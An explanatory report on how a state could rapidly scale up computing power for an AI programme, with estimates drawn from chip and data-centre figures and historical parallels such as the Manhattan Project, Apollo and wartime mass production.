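# Government mobilisation of computing power after an AI breakthrough

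## What it means to mobilise computing power

A compute mobilisation is a government-directed effort to increase the computing power available to one artificial intelligence (AI) programme faster than the market would. The scenario is that an AI system demonstrates that a far more powerful technology is within reach, and a state or an alliance decides to commit its industrial capacity to developing it. The main questions are how much computing power the state or alliance could add, and how soon. No government has yet run such a programme at full scale, so the evidence has to come from related cases, such as earlier crash programmes and the time companies take to build chip plants, data centres and power stations.

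### Compute and its units

Compute means both the computing power available to train or run AI systems and the amount of calculation it performs. The amount of calculation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication, and computing power is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A training run produces an AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs fit its training data. Inference is the computation done each time somebody uses the finished model. The same chips can usually do both training and inference.

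The size of a training run follows from a short multiplication:

FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × share of the peak actually achieved

Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision often used in training. Running 100,000 of them for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of their peak would yield about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Researchers measure such gaps in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Grok 4 took about 24 times as much computation to train as GPT-4, a gap of about 1.4 OOMs.

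A state would want more compute because training with more compute, power and data "has consistently led to better performance", according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a programme that could suddenly use 100 times more compute in one training run would be almost three years ahead of the compute trend. Its model would not necessarily be three years better, since algorithms and engineering also matter. Berg and Ho point out that developers scale up through trial runs and experiments that must happen one after another, and extra chips do little to shorten that sequence.

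Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert chip counts to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is based on chip specifications, and real performance can fall short of them.

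### Consolidation, diversion and expansion

A government can get more compute for its programme in three ways, and each runs on its own clock.

Consolidation brings existing chips under one programme. It can happen in days to months, because the chips are already in working data centres and only the user has to change. Companies already do this. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

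Mobilisation could bring together a good deal of computing power, because AI compute is spread among users even though a few companies own most of it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, so a US government would have to persuade or compel only a handful of owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the compute each developer used in December 2025, which were 1.74 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI, 1.58 million at Google DeepMind, 1.19 million at Anthropic, 1.0 million at Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million at SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The total is 6.1 million, or 3.5 times what OpenAI had alone. The margins of error are wide (DeepMind's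 figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million), but the total would still be much larger than OpenAI's share.

Few states could repeat the exercise. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the measured performance of AI supercomputers and China had 15%, and that governments' own share had shrunk. A consolidating state would therefore have to take chips from private owners, and those chips are already in use. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference, with inference serving around a billion users. A programme that took every chip would cut those users off.

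Diversion switches existing factories, or their output, from other products to AI hardware. A fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers) would make AI processors instead of phone processors, or a memory maker would send its chips to AI servers instead of laptops. This would take roughly months to about a year. The building, machines and trained staff are already in place, but the new chips still have to go through production, and the makers of every other component have to keep up. Redirecting finished components could take only weeks, while converting a production line that lacks the right equipment could take much longer than a year.

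Expansion means building new chip plants, data centres and power stations, which generally takes years, though some parts take much longer than others. Berg and Ho note that xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, when even 16 months would normally be very impressive for a similar project. Power plants above 3 gigawatts have historically taken about five years, they write, but they expect government backing to change that considerably. Because servers need electricity, the slowest part determines when the new computing power can be used.

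The three routes add up in stages because consolidation works on the stock of existing chips, while diversion and expansion work on the flow of new chips arriving each year. For example, a hypothetical country has 10 million identical AI chips that never wear out, and its leading developer uses 2 million of them. Factories add 6 million a year, of which the leading developer gets 1.2 million. The government then starts a project that takes over every chip, old and new, within a few months. At the start of the second year it diverts enough factories to double the flow to 12 million a year, and at the start of the fifth year new fabs open and double it again to 24 million.

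| End of year | Leading developer without a project (millions of chips) | Whole country without a project | The project | Chips that exist only because of the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 22 | 28 | 6 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 28 | 40 | 12 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 34 | 52 | 18 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 40 | 76 | 36 |

After one year the project has five times the compute that the leading developer would have had, without the country gaining any chips. Diversion immediately doubles production, but a year later the country's stock is only 27% larger than it would otherwise have been, because new chips add slowly to the existing stock. Expansion adds no chips for four years, then accounts for a third of the extra chips by the end of the fifth.

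In reality, deliveries are much larger relative to the existing stock than in this example. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so that year's deliveries were twice the stock that existed in January. At that rate, a government that seized all existing chips in January but let new ones go to other buyers would hold only a third of the total by December. Control of deliveries would soon matter more than control of installed chips. Chips also come into use a little after they are delivered. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported a gap of about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

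### What could count as a proof of concept

A proof of concept here is a demonstration that convinces a government that more resources would yield a much more powerful AI. An impressive product is not enough, because it doesn't show whether ten or a hundred times the compute would improve it further. A more persuasive demonstration would be a system that completes months of research or weapons design without human help, along with results from several smaller versions showing that its ability rises steadily with compute. Officials could then estimate roughly how much more capable the system would become with ten times the compute.

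Many people have forecast such systems, but even a well-founded forecast requires a finance ministry to trust the forecaster's model, and opponents of the spending can find another expert with a different model. With a working system, the government's own scientists can test it on new problems. The debate then shifts from whether the method works at all to how far it extends and what it costs, and buyers know which kind of hardware to order. Some doubt would remain, because progress could still level off.

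The closest evidence on how spending responds to a demonstration comes from private investors. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold that year, compared with about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Researchers had published curves relating compute to performance well before then, but the surge came only after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT does not explain all of the surge, because Nvidia's much faster H100 became available in volume at about the same time. Investors were also drawn by hundreds of millions of paying or potential customers, while a state would have different motives. A legislature acts through budgets and votes, so it might respond more slowly to the same result, or it might respond to a military demonstration that would not interest investors.

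### A short history of the idea

Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out much of the economic logic in interviews from 2023 onwards. He argued that once AI software can do skilled work, each advanced chip can replace expensive labour, so it becomes worthwhile to convert factories that make other chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, added a role for the state in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, where he expected the US government to take charge of AI development within a few years. In November 2024 the leading recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" aimed at artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The US Department of Energy also drew the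 comparison with the Manhattan Project in the following months.

Berg and Ho define a national project by three features: the US government starts it, it brings private AI resources together, and its spending reaches a share of national output similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak. This is narrower than mobilisation in general because it leaves out alliances and other states. Their estimate of available chips also leaves out factories that switch from other products, because it extends Nvidia's existing sales trend.

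### The baseline: what companies already spend

Any project has to be measured against what would have happened without it, and companies were already planning to spend heavily in 2026. After first-quarter earnings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned capital spending (money for long-lived assets such as buildings and servers) of up to $725 billion for the year, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. In July, Amazon raised its plan from $200 billion to $220 billion and Alphabet raised its plan from $190 billion to $195–205 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times, gives the newest total, up to $740 billion after third-quarter earnings, and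 reports that the four firms spent $207 billion in that quarter, compared with $113 billion a year earlier.

Epoch AI estimates that AI capital spending by all companies would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3% of US GDP. The four firms' $740 billion is a little over 2% of GDP, though some of it is spent on things other than AI and some is spent outside the United States. Berg and Ho put the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of GDP in its peak year, and NASA's at 0.8% at the height of Apollo. A government programme that matched NASA's peak share today would add about a third to what the four companies already spend.

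The hardware baseline is the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. Shipments have grown since. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of the baseline.

A mobilisation adds only the computing power that exceeds what the market would have added anyway. If a government buys chips that Microsoft would otherwise have bought, its programme grows without increasing the world's compute. This baseline is also rising. Quarterly additions are growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, or doubling about every nine months, so a state that doubled them overnight would be nine months ahead of the market. If it needed two years to get there, the market at that rate would already have increased quarterly additions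 about sixfold, and the state would have to double that larger figure to gain the same nine months.

It is uncertain whether private spending can keep up this pace. SpaceX, which is not among the four, plans to raise its spending from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027. But Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45 billion more in the third quarter of 2026 than their businesses brought in, whereas a year earlier they had $36 billion left over. Epoch AI says rapid growth is not guaranteed to continue after 2026. Public money would make much more difference if the companies had begun to run short of their own, provided the factories could still fill the orders.

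## The Manhattan Project and Apollo as precedents

Advocates of a national AI programme usually point to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which landed the first people on the Moon. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, as Gibbons notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026). Both programmes turned a recent scientific or technical advance into a working system at great expense, but they took quite different lengths of time to do so, and neither is typical.

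### From the MAUD report to the Trinity test

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. Splitting releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction. For two and a half years the US government treated the discovery as a research topic. Its first payment, in February 1940, was $6,000, according to the Department of Energy's official history, *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010). In May 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences ruled out a bomb before 1945, and in July a second committee could promise no immediate applications.

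A British report changed minds in Washington in 1941. The MAUD Committee, a group of scientists working for the British government, concluded that about ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily, would make a bomb that existing aircraft could carry. The committee had built nothing, but its report described how to produce the uranium and estimated that a bomb could be ready in about two years. Vannevar Bush, who ran the US government's wartime science office, took the findings to President Roosevelt in October 1941, and Roosevelt gave his approval in January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor.

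The government started to commit itself before anyone had demonstrated a self-sustaining chain reaction. In November 1942 officials agreed to skip pilot plants and go straight to industrial scale. On 1 December General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building production piles, or reactors, according to the Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb*. The next day Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first such reaction, in a pile of graphite and uranium. Roosevelt approved the full programme on 28 December.

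The Manhattan Project is only partly a case of scaling up after a proof of concept, and it suggests that a government that is frightened enough may not wait for a working system. Fermi's experiment did remove a real doubt, since DuPont had pointed out a few weeks earlier that nobody knew whether the chain reaction would work. But officials based the decision to build mainly on calculations by scientists they trusted, and they made it at a time when they feared that Germany was ahead.

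Construction of the first large uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, began on 18 February 1943. Work on the first full-scale reactor, the B Reactor at Hanford, Washington, started later that year. The start date depends on what is counted: the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Hanford B Reactor* gives 7 June, Gosling gives 27 August for the cooling-water plant, and the Department of Energy's *The B Reactor National Historic Landmark* (2020) gives October. The reactor started up on 26 September 1944, so construction took between 11 and 16 months. Hanford's first plutonium reached the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in February 1945. The laboratory's scientists exploded a plutonium bomb in the Trinity test on 16 July, four years after the MAUD report.

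Fermi's pile ran at half a watt on its first day and at 200 watts ten days later. DuPont designed the B Reactor for 250 million watts, which is 500 million times the first figure and 1.25 million times the second. The B Reactor started up just under 22 months after Fermi's pile, but did not reach full power until February 1945, according to the Hanford Site's *B Reactor*.

These ratios make the physical expansion look larger than it was. Fermi's pile already contained 400 tons of graphite and 56 tons of uranium metal and oxide, but his team had to keep its power very low because it had no cooling system. The Hanford design used 1,200 tons of graphite and 200 tons of uranium, only three or four times as much material, and the reactor could run at such high power because pumps pushed 75,000 gallons of water through it every minute. AI chips in a data centre can't be sped up to a comparable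 degree, because they already run close to their designed speed. The chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel is a closer parallel to growth from almost nothing. Glenn Seaborg's team had produced only a microscopic sample of pure plutonium by August 1942, and Gosling puts the scale-up from laboratory to production plant at about a billionfold.

### How the project bought speed

In May 1942 Vannevar Bush's advisers could not tell which of four ways of making bomb material would work, so they recommended pursuing all four at once. Gaseous diffusion forces uranium gas through a porous barrier, which lets the lighter uranium-235 through slightly faster. Electromagnetic separation bends beams of charged atoms with magnets, and centrifuges spin the gas. The fourth method makes plutonium in a nuclear reactor.

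Officials dropped the centrifuge in November 1942 because the test machines kept breaking, and in 1944 Groves added thermal diffusion, which separates uranium in tall heated columns. None of the uranium methods could produce enough on its own in time, so Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, combined them. The thermal and gaseous diffusion plants enriched the uranium slightly, and the electromagnetic plant completed the enrichment. The MAUD Committee had dismissed every method except gaseous diffusion, so a programme that followed its advice would have depended entirely on a plant that still had no usable barrier in early 1944.

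Los Alamos also hedged by studying more than one bomb design. In July 1944 its scientists found that a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of material into another, would not work with Hanford's plutonium. They turned to implosion, which squeezes the plutonium with explosives. A small group had been studying it since 1943.

Groves also let construction run ahead of design. The engineering firm Stone & Webster broke ground for the electromagnetic plant a month before the meeting that fixed its layout. DuPont started on the B Reactor before the smaller test reactor at Oak Ridge had run. This saved time, but the faults then appeared in the full-scale plants. The magnet coils in the first section of the electromagnetic plant shorted out, and Groves shut it down in December 1943. The first four sections did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

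The B Reactor stopped within two days of starting up because xenon, a by-product of the reaction, was absorbing too many neutrons. DuPont's engineers had installed many extra fuel tubes, over the objections of scientists who thought the precaution excessive. Filling those tubes raised the power enough to overcome the xenon. The spare capacity let the engineers fix a problem in the finished reactor that they would otherwise have needed a pilot plant to catch.

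The Manhattan Project got scarce materials through a priority rating, a government order that required suppliers to fill its orders before other customers' orders. Groves obtained a higher rating within two days of taking command in September 1942. Berg and Ho identify it as AAA and compare it to powers that US law still provides. When copper ran short, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury and wound the magnets with it instead.

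Priority did not help the Manhattan Project when the goods or workers it needed did not exist. The electromagnetic plant remained short of electronic tubes, generators and regulators. At Hanford, DuPont lacked labour and finished blueprints, so in the summer of 1943 it had to halt work on the separation plants and concentrate on the reactor.

Most of the industrial skill came from existing firms. DuPont built the plutonium works for its costs plus one dollar and expected to move staff from its explosives business. Tennessee Eastman, a chemical manufacturer, ran the electromagnetic plant with equipment from Westinghouse, General Electric and Allis-Chalmers. DuPont's engineers could overrule the physicists on practical matters, as they did with the fuel tubes, but they accepted that the physicists' water-cooled reactor design was better than their own.

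### Money, people and electricity

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The final cost was about 15 times an early estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. In its peak year the project took 0.4% of GDP and 1% of federal spending. Few members of Congress knew what they were paying for. In February 1944, congressional leaders in effect gave the War Department a blank cheque, and the secretary of war discouraged members who asked questions.

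Oak Ridge received 60% of the Manhattan Project's money and had more than 80,000 workers, according to the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Tennessee*. More than 45,000 people worked at Hanford at the project's height, according to the Park Service's *Hanford*. Together that is more than 125,000 workers, though the two sites may not have peaked at the same time. Planners designed the town of Oak Ridge for about 13,000 residents, but it had 75,000 by September 1945.

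The best-known figure for Oak Ridge's wartime electricity use, one-seventh of all the power produced in the United States, is wrong. Gosling writes that Oak Ridge was using that share by the end of the war, and *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, an article on the site's wartime electricity use, points out that the figure appears in Nichols's 1987 memoir. *Correcting a Persistent Manhattan Project Statistical Error* rejects it after checking it against project documents, national statistics and the records of the Tennessee Valley Authority (the federal power company in the region). The figure is therefore not evidence that a government once redirected a seventh of the country's power to a single programme. The gaseous diffusion plant did need a great deal of electricity, and Gosling describes the power station beside it as the largest steam-electric plant in the world.

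### Why Apollo took longer

Congress decided to fund Apollo in 1961, after the Soviet Union showed that human spaceflight was possible by sending the first person into space. The United States responded with a more ambitious goal, a Moon landing, which Apollo 11 achieved eight years later, in July 1969. The Manhattan Project was faster, with the Trinity test coming less than 31 months after Roosevelt gave his final approval.

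Apollo cost $19.4 billion over 14 fiscal years. That is $98 billion in 2008 dollars, more than four times the cost of the Manhattan Project. At their peaks, the two projects took about the same share of the economy, because the economy had grown by the time of Apollo. The figure of 0.8% of GDP often given for Apollo covers all of NASA. The Congressional Research Service puts Apollo alone at 0.4%. It also reports that Apollo received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in 1966, which would put the whole agency closer to 0.6% than 0.8%.

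Apollo was slower than the Manhattan Project partly because President Kennedy asked only for a Moon landing by the end of the 1960s, a deadline NASA met. Groves, by contrast, told his scientists that time mattered more than money and that even a wrong decision was better than none.

Apollo also left less room for shortcuts than the Manhattan Project. A rocket, a command ship and a lander had to work together on one flight with people aboard. Groves could run a plant that kept breaking down and repair it along the way, but a similar fault in a spacecraft could kill the crew. After a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967, NASA flew no Apollo crew until October 1968. More money could have paid for more engineers and spare rockets, but each test flight still depended on the results of the one before.

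The share of GDP spent on a project measures how much a country gives up, but it is a poor guide to how soon the country gets a result. In one respect a computing programme is closer to the Manhattan Project's plants than to a spacecraft, because a data centre can start work when it is half finished and its operators can replace chips that fail. The trial runs before a large training run have to happen one after another, so they are more like Apollo's test flights.

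### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The bomb needed a fixed quantity of material, called the critical mass, but nobody knew at first how much that was. The MAUD Committee estimated 10 kilograms, and an American committee in November 1941 estimated between 2 and 100. In 1942 theorists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer doubled the estimate of six months earlier, and in July 1943 he warned that a bomb might take three times as much as previously thought. Groves responded by doubling the size of the electromagnetic plant. Although the estimates kept changing, engineers could use them to decide how big a plant to build, and the government could tell when it had enough material for a first bomb.

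No known amount of compute guarantees an AI system that can, for example, do all the work of a research laboratory, so a government would have trouble setting an AI programme's budget and might never know when to stop. A shortfall would do less damage to an AI programme than to a bomb programme, because a government that obtained only half the chips it wanted could still train a better model than before, while half a critical mass is not enough to make a bomb.

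The starting point also differs, because public money for AI computing would come on top of heavy private spending. In 1939 and 1940 universities did most of the American work on uranium, and private foundations paid for most of it. No company was building reactors or enriching uranium on an industrial scale, so nearly everything the government built was additional. By mid-1944 it was spending $100 million a month on an industry that had not existed two years earlier. For AI, Berg and Ho estimated in 2025 that spending at Apollo's peak share of GDP would be in line with the existing trend in Nvidia's sales to US companies. To have the same effect on total supply as Groves had, a government would have to spend a much larger share of GDP.

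Much of Groves's spending went on finding out which processes worked, and trying several at once suited that problem well. Companies already know how to make AI chips and run data centres, which is an advantage because they would not have to invent their processes while building the plants. A government trying to multiply chip plants and data centres would mostly need more of the same machines. A second or third technical approach would help only where an existing method could not expand.

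### The selection problem

People remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they succeeded. A list of only successful precedents makes success look likely whatever the true odds, so any comparison must also include projects that failed.

Several countries knew about nuclear fission and worked on weapons during the Second World War, but only the United States had one by 1945. Germany had an early lead because Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission in Berlin, and from the spring of 1940 a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute there was reserved for uranium research. But German scientists were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning, and Gosling writes that the government never formed a coherent strategy. Britain had the best early theory but could not spare the resources while fighting for survival. Japan's effort lost priority as shortages grew,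 and the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949.

Germany's failure to build an atomic bomb cannot show how often full-scale crash programmes fail, because its government never committed anything like the resources that Groves had. It does show that a government may not mobilise after a scientific breakthrough, even when the country is at war and has able scientists and a head start.

The Congressional Research Service treats US energy research after the Arab oil embargo of 1973 as an example of a large peacetime effort that fell short. President Carter called the response to the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war". The government created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large projects that industry considered too risky. Oil prices then fell, the Reagan administration withdrew its support, and the corporation closed in 1986 amid environmental objections and management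 problems.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | US energy research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of funding | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 | 1974–2008 |
| Total cost (2008 dollars) | $22 billion | $98 billion | $118 billion |
| Average per year | $4 billion | $7 billion | $3 billion |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Peak share of federal spending | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Main user of the result | Government | Government | Private buyers |

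Energy research cost more in total than either the Manhattan Project or Apollo, but the government spread the money over 35 years, and annual spending never exceeded a quarter of those programmes' peak share of GDP. Low annual funding may partly explain the disappointing results. The Congressional Research Service gives more weight to differences in goals and customers. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a single, concrete goal, and the government was the customer, so it could accept almost any price. Energy research had to diversify energy supplies, protect the environment and produce technology that private buyers would choose over oil.

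An AI programme would share features with both groups. A military system for the government's own use would resemble the bomb. A programme to achieve "artificial general intelligence" would have a vaguer aim, closer to the energy case, and its results would have to compete with commercial models. It could also lose political support before the new plants opened, as synthetic fuels did when oil became cheap. AI has a large advantage over synthetic fuels because customers already pay for it.

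These cases are too few and too different to yield a probability. A proper estimate would need a list of every government attempt to scale up a new technology quickly, including those that historians have mostly ignored. It would also need to separate programmes that governments underfunded from programmes that failed despite ample funding.

The two successes do show some of what is possible. A government and its contractors can take a process from its first laboratory demonstration to industrial operation in under two years, as DuPont did at Hanford. But people involved at the time were much less sure of the outcome than later accounts suggest. In November 1942, DuPont's own managers judged that plutonium could be mass-produced by 1945 under the best of circumstances, but that the chances were low. They may have been right about the odds, since the historical record would look the same whether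 success had been likely or unlikely.

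## Wartime mass production and Operation Warp Speed

An AI programme would need millions of nearly identical chips, so it would have more in common with the wartime industries that mass-produced aircraft, ships, rubber and medicines than with the Manhattan Project, which needed only enough plutonium and enriched uranium for a few bombs. Operation Warp Speed, the US government's COVID-19 vaccine programme, is a recent peacetime example of such mass production.

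### Four wartime industries

US output in round numbers grew as follows:

| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft | 6,000 | 19,000 | 48,000 | 86,000 | 96,000 |
| Liberty ships | 0 | fewer than 10 | 540 | 1,240 | 720 |
| Synthetic rubber (tons) | very little | 8,000 | 22,000 | 230,000 | 760,000 |
| Penicillin (billion units) | 0 | almost none | almost none | 21 | 1,660 |

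President Roosevelt asked for 50,000 military aircraft in May 1940. Ilzetzki (2023) writes in *Learning by Necessity* that the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets thought the country lacked the capacity to build them. Manufacturers passed that total a little over two years later, and in 1944 alone they built almost twice as many. Output tripled in 1941, then grew by a factor of 2.5 in 1942, 1.8 in 1943 and only 1.1 in 1944.

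Roosevelt's later targets were too high. After Pearl Harbor he demanded 60,000 aircraft for 1942 and 125,000 for 1943, according to the website Weapons and Warfare. Robert Lovett, an assistant secretary of war, compared the larger figure to "asking a hen to lay an ostrich egg". The factories delivered about 80% of the first target and just under 70% of the second. In these figures, a small training aircraft counts the same as a four-engined bomber.

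Aircraft output is hard to divide neatly between old and new plants. Ilzetzki writes that the average aircraft plant dated from 1934, so many plants existed before the surge. Car makers converted factories to produce engines and parts, but they also put up new buildings and staffed them with their own managers.

The Liberty ship was a standard cargo vessel that the government ordered in bulk from January 1941. The first, the *Patrick Henry*, took 244 days from keel laying to delivery at the end of that year. The yards later cut the average to about 42 days. In 1943 they delivered 3.4 ships a day, according to Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 3*, so going from the decision to full volume took about two years. New yards built most of the ships because the Navy's orders already filled the established ones. Liberty output fell in 1944 partly because yards were switching to a faster design.

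Synthetic rubber production depended almost entirely on new plants. Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut the United States off from most of its natural rubber, and the country had hardly any synthetic rubber industry to convert, so the government paid to build one. Output nearly tripled in 1942 but reached only 22,000 tons, because most of the plants were still under construction. It grew tenfold in 1943 as the plants opened, and by 1944 it was more than 90 times the 1941 level.

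Penicillin output grew even faster, from almost nothing. Two Oxford scientists brought the mould to the United States in July 1941, but for two years companies could make only tiny amounts of the drug. They then learned to grow the mould in deep tanks instead of on the surface of shallow vessels, and output rose about 80-fold between 1943 and 1944. Pfizer converted an ice factory in Brooklyn into a large plant, which opened in March 1944, while other producers built new plants. Better strains of mould and better nutrients also raised the yield of each tank, so output could grow much faster than floor space.

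Rubber and penicillin output grew by enormous factors because production started from very low levels. The AI chip industry is already large, so aircraft are the closer comparison. Aircraft output grew 16-fold in four years, doubling each year on average.

### Willow Run

The Ford Motor Company's bomber plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, became a symbol of American mass production, but it started poorly. The Army Air Corps sent Ford letters of intent for the B-24, a four-engined bomber, on 21 February 1941. Ford broke ground on 18 April, according to *Chronology*, a timeline of wartime defence work. A caption from The Henry Ford museum, *Edsel Ford, P.E. Martin, and Charles Sorensen Breaking Ground*, dates the event to September 1940, but April is more likely because September was five months before the Army's letters.

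The building went up quickly. Workers were making parts there by September 1941, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. The Ann Arbor District Library dates the start of production to November and says the first complete B-24 left the assembly line ten months later. That was about 17 months after the ground-breaking. Willow Run had more floor space for making aircraft than Boeing, Douglas and Consolidated combined, but it still lacked effective tools and a trained workforce.

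Ford invested in tools that could make the same part thousands of times, which saved labour only if the design did not change. But the government kept changing the B-24, and each change required slow, expensive work on the assembly line. Critics began to call the plant "Will it Run". Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee investigating waste in the defence programme, visited in April 1942 and again in February 1943.

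Willow Run was also short of workers. *This Day In History* describes how Ford eventually recruited people from the South, hired women and benefited from new housing for employees. The workforce grew to more than 42,000. Ilzetzki describes how the armed forces reconciled mass production with changing needs across the aircraft industry. They bought standard models from the manufacturers and sent the finished aircraft to separate centres for modification.

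By 1944, roughly three years after Ford broke ground, Willow Run was producing about one bomber an hour. That rate applied only to working hours. One an hour around the clock would be more than 700 a month, and Ford's *We Played a Major Role in the "Arsenal of Democracy"* claims 540 a month by the end of the war. The plant made over 8,600 B-24s before production ended in June 1945, an average of about 250 a month from the first complete bomber onwards, which is less than half of Ford's figure for the end of the war. A planner who assumed full output from the day the building was ready would have expected it more than two years too early.

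### Learning curves and added machinery

Part of the improvement at plants like Willow Run came from experience. A learning curve describes how the labour or cost per unit falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output doubles. If that share is r, the formula is:

hours for unit n = hours for unit 1 × n^(−b), where b = −log₂(1 − r)

Suppose the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours of work and each doubling of total output cuts the hours per aircraft by 20%. The second aircraft then takes 80,000 hours, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. After ten doublings, the 1,024th takes about 10,700 hours. A workforce supplying a million hours a month could build ten aircraft a month at first and 93 by then, without hiring anybody. Further savings are harder to get, because the next 20% requires another 1,024 aircraft.

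The result depends heavily on the rate. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* gives about 20% per doubling for solar energy and 5% to 40% in other industries. At 5%, the 1,024th aircraft would still take about 60,000 hours, while at 40% it would take about 600.

Liberty ships are the classic example of a learning curve, but experience does not explain all of the improvement, because the shipyards were also adding cranes, workshops and storage yards. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, collected records of this investment from the US National Archives. He found that accounting for it changes the estimated learning rate, so part of the apparent learning came from the new capital. The yards also gained some of their speed at the expense of quality, he found. Several Liberty ships developed serious cracks, which Naval Gazing attributes to design flaws and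 poor welding.

Another problem with learning curves is that cause and effect can run in both directions. Governments tend to give the largest orders to the plants they expect to perform best, and those plants would show both high output and rising productivity even if experience taught them nothing. Ilzetzki deals with this by looking at changes in military strategy. When the armed forces wanted more bombers and fewer fighters, for example, every bomber plant got more orders, however well it was performing. Using monthly records from 61 aircraft plants, he finds that a 1% rise in demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent in the average plant.

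In the year after a rise in demand, productivity grew 60% to 100% more in the plants that had already been using their workers and machines most intensively. These plants moved from custom work to production lines, sent more work to subcontractors and reduced absenteeism. This suggests that suppliers to a compute programme might still find ways to produce more when running near their limits. But aircraft makers had a lot to improve because their original methods were close to handcrafting. Advanced chip plants have been automated for decades, and their owners already have strong reasons to raise output.

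### Did mobilisation make industry more productive?

Many economists and historians have seen the war as a production miracle, in which American factories became much more efficient by filling huge orders. Rockoff, in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, describes this as the story his generation of economic historians grew up with. The economist Robert Gordon argued in 2016 that wartime mobilisation also laid the foundations for growth after the war. Field (2017), in *The Impact of World War II on the Growth of U.S. Potential*, replied that the mass production of ships, aircraft and munitions had little relevance to the postwar economy.

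Alexander Field, an economic historian at Santa Clara University, argues in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023) that manufacturing became less productive during the war. He estimates that total factor productivity, the output that industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital, fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944. Between 1941 and 1945 it fell by 5.1% a year, or almost a fifth in total.

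*The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* attributes the decline in productivity mainly to manufacturers' sudden, radical switch from goods they knew well to goods that were new to them. Most of what they learned applied only to the new products, and it lost its value when the government stopped buying them. Shortages also hurt productivity. Enemy action reduced supplies of natural rubber, and of petroleum on the East Coast, so mobilisation did not cause the whole decline.

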